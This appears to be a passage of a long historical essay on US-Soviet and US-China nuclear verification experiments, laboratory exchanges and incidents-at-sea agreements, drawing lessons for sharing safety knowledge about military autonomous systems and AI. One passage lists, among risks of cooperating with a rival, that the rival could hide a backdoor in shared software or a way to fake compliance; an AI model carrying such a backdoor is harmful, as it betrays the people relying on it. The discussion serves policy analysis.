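Seismometers could not show whether a sea-launched cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. American missiles with nuclear warheads could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe, but they looked the same from outside as those with conventional warheads. The Soviet Union wanted the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), then under negotiation, to limit sea-launched cruise missiles. American negotiators replied that no one could check such a limit without intrusive inspections. According to Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), the two governments agreed in December 1987 to carry out experiments on verifying a limit, but none had taken place when Cochran and Velikhov decided to arrange their own.

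Soviet scientists also disagreed about how far away a warhead could be detected. Valeri Barsukov, who directed the Vernadsky Institute of Geochemistry, had told Velikhov that he could detect warheads from kilometres away, and Gorbachev announced the claimed breakthrough before anyone had checked it. Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet Space Research Institute, thought the idea was nonsense. He and von Hippel set up a joint study, which Fetter, Frolov and colleagues published as *Detecting nuclear warheads* (1990). It concluded that radiation counters could detect an ordinary, unshielded warhead from tens of metres away.

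On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet teams tested several kinds of detector on the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The Soviet navy had removed all but one of the ship's nuclear-armed missiles, and the crew opened a hatch so the visitors could see the tip of the remaining one.

The American team brought a germanium detector, which measures the energy of each gamma ray that strikes it. Radioactive materials give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so these measurements show which ones an object contains. The team placed the detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. An officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, stood by to enforce a ten-minute limit, but the team added time for setup and calibration and collected data for about 24 minutes. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990)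 reported finding uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons, and thought the same equipment could have identified both from about four metres.

Physicists from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute flew helicopters carrying neutron detectors past the warhead and detected it from about 70 metres. One form of plutonium splits spontaneously and releases neutrons, which pass through material more easily than gamma rays do. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues write in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2009) that the Soviet Navy operated the equipment. The Kurchatov physicists later told Cochran that they had used it to spy on American warships, and they showed von Hippel photographs of American sailors waving at the helicopter.

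Two other Soviet systems failed. A large detector on a ship alongside could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from the natural radioactivity of the *Slava*'s steel. A gamma-ray telescope from Barsukov's institute had reportedly located the warhead from 12 metres in port, but it found nothing from the shore at Yalta. Soviet officials as well as foreigners had therefore seen a claim of detection from kilometres away fail.

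Everyone involved knew the warhead was there, so the successful trials showed only that some instruments could find an unshielded warhead on deck. The scientists agreed afterwards that shielding or a nearby nuclear reactor could hide one. Yuli Khariton, who ran a Soviet weapons laboratory, had objected that gamma-ray measurements might reveal the warhead's design, but Gorbachev overruled him. American weapons scientists later compared the results with designs they could think of and found one that matched fairly well. Cochran and von Hippel both doubt that this harmed Soviet security.

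The experiment did not change the American position in the START talks. The two governments settled for a separate limit of 880 deployed nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea on each side and agreed to exchange numbers each year. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected Cochran's proposal to move such weapons ashore, arguing in part that no one had found an effective way to verify the change.

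In autumn 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev nevertheless promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from their surface ships, with no joint verification. A coup attempt in Moscow had just raised fears about who would control the Soviet arsenal, which explains the timing better than the experiment does. The scientific results are still useful. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) drew on the 1989 trials to explain how one might detect a warhead in orbit.

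### Did the experiments change policy?

The protocols to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty are good evidence of whether the experiments shaped policy directly, because they set out how the two states would check each other's explosions. If the experiments did shape policy directly, the protocols should contain something that the governments had not already decided to seek. The US Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September 1990, after the governments had agreed on the protocols.

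The main American decision came before NRDC's private project. Reagan invited Soviet experts to watch a CORRTEX measurement in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement. His administration then used the project as leverage, refusing to let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed stations around the Nevada site unless they also observed a nuclear explosion and a CORRTEX demonstration. The Joint Verification Experiment put the American proposal into practice, and the two governments later accepted on-site measurement but left the 150-kiloton limit unchanged.

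Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. They quote Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988, soon after leaving a senior Pentagon post, that some officials saw the method's limitations as virtues because time spent on it would help hold off demands for a ban. Gaffney opposed a ban, so he had little reason to invent this. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Soviet negotiators went along because they did not want to offend Washington while they were seeking cuts in strategic and conventional forces.

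The Russian researchers Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, give the scientists more credit. They argue that stalled negotiations began to progress because the seismic project had demonstrated mutual monitoring and experts had shown that the accusations of Soviet cheating were mistaken. The American position did soften in February 1990, when the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. But American scientists had known about the bias since the 1960s, and relations between the two governments were improving anyway. The joint work may have made it easier for officials to accept a correction they could have made years earlier.

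The joint experiments' influence on Soviet policy is easier to see. Talks on banning underground tests had failed in 1962, partly because Moscow would accept no more than two or three inspections a year. In 1986 it let foreigners run instruments near its main test site, though the United States conceded nothing in return. *The paradox of state strength (2009)* concludes that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing in the 1980s. Velikhov had needed to persuade only one leader. After 1989, changes in the Soviet system left advocates like him freer to promote their ideas but less effective.

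In 1987 he also arranged for American members of Congress and NRDC scientists to inspect an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Pentagon suspected was meant to direct missile defences. The scientists worked out from the spacing of its receivers that its wavelength was too long for that purpose. It was an early-warning radar, which was less threatening, but the visit also confirmed that its inland location broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation and the government began to tear down the radar.

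Congress forced a halt to US nuclear testing in October 1992. Von Hippel traces the pressure for the halt back to the stations in Kazakhstan, but by the time Congress acted, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia and France had stopped testing.

### Why the measurements were persuasive

The experiments measured ground motion, the speed of a shock wave, and radiation. These quantities do not depend on who owns the instrument, so American and Soviet scientists could check the same recording even if they disagreed on other matters. Software is harder to measure because no single reading shows how an autonomous patrol boat will behave.

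Some of the measurements could be compared with a known limit. Any nuclear explosion would have breached the moratorium, and the 1974 treaty set a limit of 150 kilotons. The detectors on the *Slava* also produced good data, but the governments had not agreed on how many nuclear missiles a ship could carry or whether inspectors could come aboard to count them. Even when a limit was precise, people could disagree about how much verification it needed. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that their demands are affected by their views of a treaty's benefits and of Soviet motives.

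It also mattered that both sides understood the instruments. Soviet seismologists helped run the stations in Kazakhstan, and Soviet physicists took their own gamma-ray measurements on the *Slava*. They did not have to take American results on trust and could recognise when a Soviet system had failed.

All of this depended on political leaders allowing access. Gorbachev overruled the head of a weapons laboratory, and Reagan opened the Nevada site to an experiment that suited his policy. Cochran recalls that NRDC was no longer needed once the two countries' weapons laboratories began working together directly in the 1990s. But according to Von Hippel and Kurokawa, visits to Russia's nuclear weapons institutes virtually ended after Vladimir Putin succeeded Boris Yeltsin at the end of 1999, because intelligence officials feared that the guests were after secrets.

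## Can rivals share safety knowledge without giving away military advantage?

Visitors who come to make weapons safer may also learn how to make better ones, so Russian intelligence officials distrusted the Americans who visited. In the early 1960s, the US government had weighed a similar risk over permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from arming or detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a nuclear war, so the United States had good reason to want the Soviet Union to have such locks too.

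Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the United States shared the basic lock designs with the Soviet Union. They attribute this to two facts: both governments saw that the locks made accidental escalation less likely, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. Although a lock does not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate, it may bring some military benefit, since a government that trusts its locks can move weapons closer to the front with less fear of losing control of them.

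Their account draws on *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks when one nuclear power can help another control its arsenal. Ding's answer depends on the technology as well as on politics. A state can share a simple device by describing in general terms how it works and letting the rival's engineers build their own. Sharing a complex system also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn by working beside people who already have it. This takes repeated visits and some trust between the specialists. Ding compares American decisions about helping the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and concludes that help with complex systems depends on these relationships.

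The earliest locks were simply wired into a weapon's firing system, while later versions encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for American help with the locks. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that US Energy Department officials refused because they thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. Agnew considered the refusal short-sighted. By 1994 scientists at Los Alamos suspected that China might have obtained help from Russia instead.

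### Two laboratory programmes

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start programmes with weapons laboratories in Russia and China. He strongly supports such contact, and his account of it is partly a defence of his own work, but he also reports a good deal that supports the case against such exchanges.

The Russian programme began in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia's weapons institutes were short of money and their staff were leaving for other jobs. Russia and the United States both saw that someone might steal or sell nuclear material. Three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began working directly with the Russian institutes, while the US government paid for a wider effort to keep former Soviet weapons, materials and experts secure.

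The scientists met as equals. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so neither side had much to learn about the basics of building a bomb. They began with fundamental research, such as fusion experiments driven by explosives, which Hecker considers the best way to build trust before turning to sensitive subjects. The work on nuclear material combined physical protection with measurement and record-keeping, so that staff would notice if plutonium went missing. Better records do little to improve a warhead. Hecker saw conditions for himself on dozens of visits to Russian nuclear sites. The programme lasted more than a decade, although visits to the weapons institutes became rare under Putin.

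In China, the two sides saw the danger differently. On his first visit, in March 1994, Hecker found that safety and security practices at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing were lax or non-existent, but his Chinese hosts were more interested in fundamental science. Hu Side, then head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, later told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related tasks.

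The two sides also differed over who could approve the work. The academy's director could authorise foreign visits and scientific projects himself, but he needed approval from higher up for contact with foreign officials. Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged many of the early visits, advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". In Washington, the State Department authorised the programme in July 1994 but limited it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies then reviewed what the laboratories did.

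These limits excluded the safety problem that most worried Los Alamos. In 1994 its scientists concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety. A warhead is one-point safe if it produces no significant nuclear explosion when its conventional explosive is accidentally set off at a single point. Chinese scientists wanted to cooperate on warhead safety, but it is hard to explain how to make a warhead one-point safe without discussing warhead design.

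China's last nuclear tests show how closely safety and military value can be connected. Chinese scientists told Hecker in October 1994 that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. They carried out one that same week without telling their visitors. According to a 2025 book by the researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads that later allowed China to put several on one missile. Another test, in July 1996, demonstrated explosives less likely to go off by accident. The scientists' explanation to Hecker was therefore true, but it left out the work on more advanced warheads.

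Joint workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at the civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how a complete system for protecting nuclear material would work. The Americans could see the equipment operating there, but they could not check whether the weapons sites had installed anything similar.

### The Cox report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American companies had passed missile technology to China when they used Chinese rockets to launch satellites. The committee later turned to nuclear espionage. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine-launched warhead, and information about six other warheads. The committee's classified report, completed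 in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised for his time in solitary confinement. Hecker, a critic of the Cox report, still calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

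A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence that April. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons development. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no effect on the missiles China had deployed. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of contacts between the laboratories, since they might help with safety and non-proliferation. Scholars at Stanford faulted the Cox report for factual errors and unwarranted conclusions.

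None of this shows that the joint programme leaked warhead designs. The informant came forward before the first workshop, and its projects dealt with nuclear material. However, Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1980s, and it is still unclear how China obtained the information. Hecker says no one has ever proved the accusations of espionage at Los Alamos.

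The Chinese government cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox report, and Congress and US agencies strongly discouraged such contact. In January 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume it. But General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, demanded a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been both legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the US agency responsible for the laboratories, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists, because many people in China believed its claim that they had relied on stolen designs. Qian would not drop his demand, and the weapons laboratories never resumed their programme.

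Civilian cooperation recovered sooner. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material. The two governments later set up a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford's unofficial technical work with Chinese nuclear specialists between 2014 and 2020, which included security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Official work on nuclear security has since broken down, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit. NTI hosted an unofficial (Track II) meeting with Chinese partners at the training centre in July 2026.

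### What American law allows

Congress also responded to the espionage findings with section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000. It bars the defence secretary from approving contact with the Chinese armed forces that would create a security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, lists most of them, including nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, advanced logistics and joint warfighting experiments. The section also covers access to Defense Department laboratories, but exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian exercises.

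Congress wanted to know about past contacts as well as future ones, so the Pentagon had to list every visit by a general or admiral since 1993 and any exposure to classified information, according to a Department of Defense memorandum. China has complained that the law, American arms sales to Taiwan and American reconnaissance near the Chinese coast are obstacles to military relations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) describes Congress's influence on these relations as significant and notes that Congress could keep, repeal or change the law.

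The phrase "inappropriate exposure" leaves the Pentagon some discretion. American officers could probably discuss with Chinese officers how a crewless boat should signal that it has lost its radio link. A joint trial of armed autonomous boats would be much harder to justify, because it would come close to several of the listed subjects. Section 1201 does not apply to universities or private research groups.

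Congress first passed the Wolf Amendment in 2011 as a condition on science funding. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending their money on bilateral work with China unless Congress specifically allows it, or unless they certify, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. Because the amendment is part of annual spending law, Congress has to decide each year whether to keep it. The House took up the relevant bill for fiscal 2026 on 8 January 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

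In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. It would therefore not cover a government project on testing autonomous boats. University researchers can work together without the agreement, although they have to consider sanctions and export controls. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner in AI safety since 2017, although most American work in that field has no foreign co-author.

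The political mood in Washington still favours restriction. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of failing to protect its research and so helping China's military rise. Hecker says it "sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report".

### What contact teaches a rival

Supporters of section 1201 argued that the US government had been careless. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* criticizes the Clinton administration for giving Chinese officers broad access to American warships, exercises and military manuals. The Congressional Research Service (2005) describes a continuing dispute over whether military contacts had achieved much for the United States and whether they had improved China's ability to fight.

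Hecker's account gives some support to those who favour restriction. He thinks China's scientists were more interested in how American laboratories recruited people, ran experiments and checked computer models than in the details of any weapon. He argues that a good way of doing research can outlast a stolen design, which soon goes out of date. China's weapons academy has since become a modern scientific organisation, apparently modelled on the American system. If Hecker is right, a visit could have military value even if no one revealed a secret. However, students and published papers carried the same lessons, so it is hard to say how much the laboratory visits added.

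This complicates Ding's advice. The long working relationships that pass on tacit knowledge about safety can also pass on tacit knowledge about weapons. In the 1990s the exchange would also have been lopsided, because China had carried out only about 45 nuclear tests and had more to learn.

Hecker replies that the restrictions did the United States more harm than good. It lost one of its few ways to learn about China's nuclear weapons complex, along with early discussions on warhead safety and on verifying a test ban. China improved its laboratories anyway, and its weapons scientists kept working with Russian ones. He accepts that the United States should protect the technologies in which it leads, but thinks it should concentrate on staying ahead instead of trying to slow China down.

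The United States benefited militarily from its view into China's programme, and Chinese officials could have objected on the same grounds as American critics did. When five Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, their hosts knew that three of them were associated with intelligence work on foreign weapons. Contact on these terms can continue as long as each side believes it is learning enough to make up for what it reveals.

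China-US Focus argues that section 1201 failed, since China's armed forces grew much stronger in the sixteen years after Congress passed it, but they might have grown faster without the law. Hecker likewise cannot show what continued cooperation would have achieved. The better criticism is that the Cox affair ended the weapons laboratories' part in protecting nuclear material along with everything else, even though that work had high safety value and little military value.

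RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) proposes a narrower kind of contact, in which experts discuss risk management and incident reporting and avoid technical subjects. It draws on the history of permissive action links to argue that the United States may again find it in its own interest to make a competitor safer, and that talks between experts now could make cooperation possible later. Avoiding technical subjects would reduce the danger of leaks but, by Ding's reasoning, would also exclude much of the practical knowledge that makes complex systems safe.

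### Sorting what militaries know about autonomous systems

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to decide what to share. They consider four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work may make AI more capable everywhere.
- It may help the rival more than oneself.
- It may expose sensitive information about other strategic technology.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

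They rate four dangers for each of four kinds of cooperation. Agreed protocols and good practice have the lowest risk, rated "minimal" on all four dangers, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Research on verification also rates well, although it could expose sensitive hardware and a rival might hide a way to fake compliance. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are riskier, and both receive a "moderate" rating for exposing sensitive information.

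The ratings are judgements about AI research in general, and the paper does not estimate how much safety each kind of cooperation would bring. A navy has to compare the harm an exchange would prevent with the information it would reveal, so applying the ratings to the patrol boat at the reef takes further reasoning.

| Knowledge | Safety value | Military value | A safer form to share |
|---|---|---|---|
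| Test methods | High, because both navies could find faults before a boat goes to sea | Low for general procedures, higher for scenarios taken from war plans | A procedure for cutting the radio link at random moments and recording what the boat does |
| Accident reports | High if they arrive quickly | Moderate, because the place and cause may reveal a mission or a weakness | A short form giving the boat's position, its behaviour and whether anyone controls it |
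| Failure modes | High | Low for faults that most boats share, very high for faults an enemy can trigger | General patterns, and particular faults after the owner has fixed them |
| Evaluation data | Moderate | High, because the data show how well the boat sees, steers and attacks | Confirmation that the boat passed an agreed safety test |

Failure modes are the hardest safety knowledge to share. Suppose a certain kind of jamming makes the patrol boat turn sharply. A destroyer captain who knew this could switch off the jammer to avoid a collision, but in a war the same captain could use the jammer to disable a whole fleet of these boats. The boat's owner might fix the fault before reporting it. The report would then come too late to explain the turn at the reef, but it could still help the other navy find the same fault in its own boats.

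Test methods can also turn into military improvements. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This is useful in evaluations because it brings out the model's best performance, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Similarly, a simulator that invents difficult encounters to expose a boat's steering faults could also train the boat to get past a warship's defences. Two navies might therefore exchange a written description of their safety tests and keep the simulators to themselves.

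Sharing accident reports requires less technical trust, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an accident. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident, then agreeing on how serious an incident must be to require a report, who should receive the report and what it should contain. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories, so they miss accidents that armed forces do not disclose.

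Ding's distinction applies here too. Two navies can describe a light signal for a lost radio link on a single page, much as the United States could describe an early lock. Finding rare faults in software that has learned from data takes more practice. Engineers learn it best by studying a real system's code and records, which the owner has most reason to hide. The two navies' engineers could instead practise together on a civilian boat that neither navy uses, then apply the methods at home. The 1998 demonstration in Beijing worked roughly this way. The Americans showed their methods at a civilian institute and never entered the weapons sites. Hecker believes the weapons sites later benefited through the institute, but he cannot say how much they adopted, because by then the Americans had lost direct contact with them.

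## Why did navy-to-navy agreements work better for some rivals than for others?

Two navies can avoid collisions without learning how each other's ships work, because an agreement on encounters at sea covers things both crews can see, such as distance, speed and the direction of the guns. It reveals far less than a visit to a weapons laboratory. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such an agreement in 1972, and their officers kept meeting to review it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The United States and China have signed more documents on the subject, starting in 1998, but China called off the meetings in August 2022 because an American politician had visited Taiwan.

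### The collisions that led to the 1972 agreement

The deadliest early encounters were in the air. Between 1945 and 1960, mostly one-sided air battles killed more than one hundred American and Soviet aviators, according to the naval historian David Winkler, quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018). The two governments exchanged protest notes and complained at the United Nations, with mixed results. In the 1960s the danger spread to the sea, as the Soviet Union turned its coastal navy into an ocean-going one and the Vietnam War brought American and Soviet ships closer together. Ships bumped each other, and both ships and aircraft made threatening movements. Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of Winkler's book of the same name.

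The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. The first round opened in Moscow in October 1971. After a second round in Washington, US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow.

The negotiators disagreed most about whether to fix how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. The Soviet side wanted set distances, while the Americans wanted general rules of conduct. A fixed distance is easier to check, but it also gives every warship a moving zone that others must stay out of. That probably did not appeal to the U.S. Navy, which was used to sailing wherever the law allowed. Richard Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that a deal became possible only when the Soviet side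 gave way, on the understanding that the two navies could return to the question. They never settled it, and in 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining that the agreement specified no distances.

### From a breach to a protest

Suppose a Soviet destroyer is following an American aircraft carrier. Under the rules that FAS summarises, the destroyer may watch the carrier but must keep a safe distance, stay out of the carrier's formation and avoid embarrassing or endangering it. When the destroyer manoeuvres nearby, it must use accepted international signals. It may not aim its guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the carrier, launch objects towards it or shine a searchlight at its bridge. Soviet aircraft may not practise attacks on the carrier or perform aerobatics above it. The same rules apply to American ships and aircraft that follow Soviet ones.

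Each navy must also give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of any planned activity that could endanger ships or aircraft, and tell nearby vessels when submarines are exercising. At American insistence, however, the agreement has no rules for submarines that meet underwater, as the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes.

If a Soviet destroyer cut across an American carrier's bow, the carrier's captain reported it and the US Navy complained directly to the naval attaché at the Soviet embassy in Washington. If the behaviour continued, American officers raised it at the annual review. The agreement didn't need inspectors, because the harassed crew witnessed the incident and could photograph it. A photograph couldn't show why the destroyer had turned, but the officers at the review could agree that such turns should stop without agreeing on the motive.

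### Annual reviews in good years and bad

Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in May 1973, told its members to be completely honest and to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". In *Trust Began with a Lie*, Winkler (2016) recounts that an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage on the way to Washington. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely told him that the Americans were still searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. The review also led to a protocol that barred both sides from simulating attacks on each other's non-military ships.

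The agreement passed its first serious test during the Arab-Israeli war later that year. A harder one came in 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The US Navy had sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April. American officers protested to the Soviet attaché, but two more incidents followed. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review planned for 12 May in Moscow, and that another admiral advised the Pentagon to approve a 90-day delay if the Navy's head asked for one.

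M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against postponing the review. Postponement might let the Soviet Union claim that the United States had breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. Cifrino also pointed out that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow on schedule but refused lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts, somewhat hurt, kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The social programme stayed modest for years. Visiting Soviet officers toured New York and Newport in 1979, but their outings in 1981 included a home and garden shop in suburban Virginia.

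On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin Island, and the Soviet Navy then harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, according to Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, the Soviet officers did everything they could to restore confidence. Another member of the American delegation, Captain Edward Melanson, thought the Soviet officers valued the agreement partly because dealing directly with the US Navy set their service apart from the rest of the Soviet armed forces.

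The meetings of 1980 and 1984 are better evidence that the channel worked than the friendly ones of the early 1970s, because relations were bad at the time. The 1980 meeting also casts some doubt on the idea that naval officers will protect such a channel if politicians leave it to them. Admirals leaned towards delaying it, and a lawyer in the Office of the Secretary of Defense won the argument for going.

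### How much safer did the sea become?

Officials who worked with the agreement believed it made encounters safer. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Winkler writes that the number fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, and CNAS concludes that collisions and near-collisions became rarer and less severe. None of them gives yearly counts, so it is hard to judge how far incidents fell or how much the agreement contributed. Relations were already improving in 1972, and Soviet captains might have behaved better without it.

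Lehman's description of the reviews is more persuasive because it connects particular complaints with particular changes. He said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, American officers raised it at the next annual meeting, "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed its own procedures after Soviet officers objected to the way American aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers that approached American exercises.

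The 1972 agreement helped less where the two governments disagreed about who controlled the water. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped American warships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The Americans were claiming innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a state's coastal waters if they don't threaten it. CNAS counts the deliberate bumping of the 1980s as a violation of the agreement, but the agreement covered the high seas, so the Black Sea collisions arguably fell outside it. The two governments addressed the problem in a separate statement on innocent passage.

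According to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed navy-to-navy agreements with the Soviet Union. The United States continued its reviews with Russia, although with gaps of several years. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) describes a July 2018 meeting in Moscow, held after Congress had restricted military cooperation with Russia over Ukraine. By then the rules were restraining Russian pilots less well. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea, and Moss lists several other low passes over American destroyers.

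### American and Chinese rules

The American and Chinese defence ministries began with meetings and added rules much later. In January 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Its full title, as FAS gives it, describes "a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety", which is roughly what it created. Officers could now meet to discuss safety, but captains and pilots received no new instructions. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, China. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans aboard the surveillance plane for eleven days while the two governments argued over blame.

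In April 2014 the navies of more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in the Chinese port of Qingdao. The code is a short manual for naval ships and aircraft that meet by chance. It advises commanders to keep a safe distance and gives them standard signals and radio phrases, so that crews who share no language can tell each other what they are doing. It also advises them not to aim weapons or fire-control radar at the other side, dazzle its crew or fly aerobatics nearby. The code is not legally binding, and it covers navies but not coast guards, which take part in many confrontations in the South China Sea.

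The two defence ministries agreed on two memoranda of their own that November. One provides for notice of major military activities, and the other sets rules of behaviour for encounters at sea. They added an annex on encounters between aircraft in September 2015. CNAS notes that these texts, like the 1972 agreement, rely heavily on existing rules and means of communication. It also reports that Chinese warships have risked collision with American ones several times despite the memorandum on encounters at sea.

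Since 2015, then, American and Chinese crews have had instructions much like those that American and Soviet crews received in 1972. The absence of rules may help explain the trouble before 2014, but it can't explain why Chinese and American officers have found it so hard to keep meeting since then. (None of these texts was designed with crewless craft in mind, which creates a further problem.)

### Who gains from safer surveillance?

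American and Soviet ships met in many parts of the world, and each navy followed the other's ships, so a rule against harassment protected both. American and Chinese forces meet mostly near China, often because the Americans have come to watch Chinese forces or to challenge a Chinese claim. One such claim concerns the exclusive economic zone, a belt of sea reaching up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing and other resources. According to Washington University in St. Louis, Winkler's book describes China's attempts to claim sovereignty over these waters and the US Navy's efforts to counter them.

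Chinese officials have long objected that safety rules encourage close surveillance of their coast by making it less dangerous. An example with invented figures shows why the two governments could judge the same rules differently. Suppose the United States sends 500 surveillance flights a year towards the Chinese coast, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision. There would be about five collisions every ten years. If new rules halve the danger of each flight and the United States responds by sending 600 flights a year, collisions fall to about three every ten years. American officials would call this a success, while Chinese officials would object to the 100 extra flights a year.

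The Chinese argument is based on the assumption that fear of a collision keeps some American aircraft away. There is little evidence for this, since American surveillance flights near China resumed within weeks of the Hainan collision. A collision can also kill Chinese pilots, as that one did. But China can dislike rules that treat the flights as normal even if it doesn't believe danger will stop them altogether. The 1972 agreement also treated surveillance as normal, but the Soviet Union was doing a great deal of it and got the same protection in return. China may have more to gain from such rules as its navy operates farther from home.

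The Black Sea collisions suggest that location mattered more than anything peculiar to China. Soviet commanders used their ships to push American ones out of Soviet-controlled waters, even though their navy valued the 1972 agreement and relations with Washington were improving. China claims much of the South China Sea, so a far larger share of its encounters with American ships take place in waters it regards as its own than Soviet encounters did.

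The two governments also disagree about whether contact is a reward for good behaviour or a tool for when relations are bad. Adam Smith, a Democratic congressman who led a delegation to Beijing in October 2025, expressed the American view when he called it "dangerous for us not to be having regular communications". Washington has not always acted on this principle. In 1980, when it had the most to complain about, its navy considered postponing the review with Moscow because of Soviet behaviour.

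### The break in August 2022

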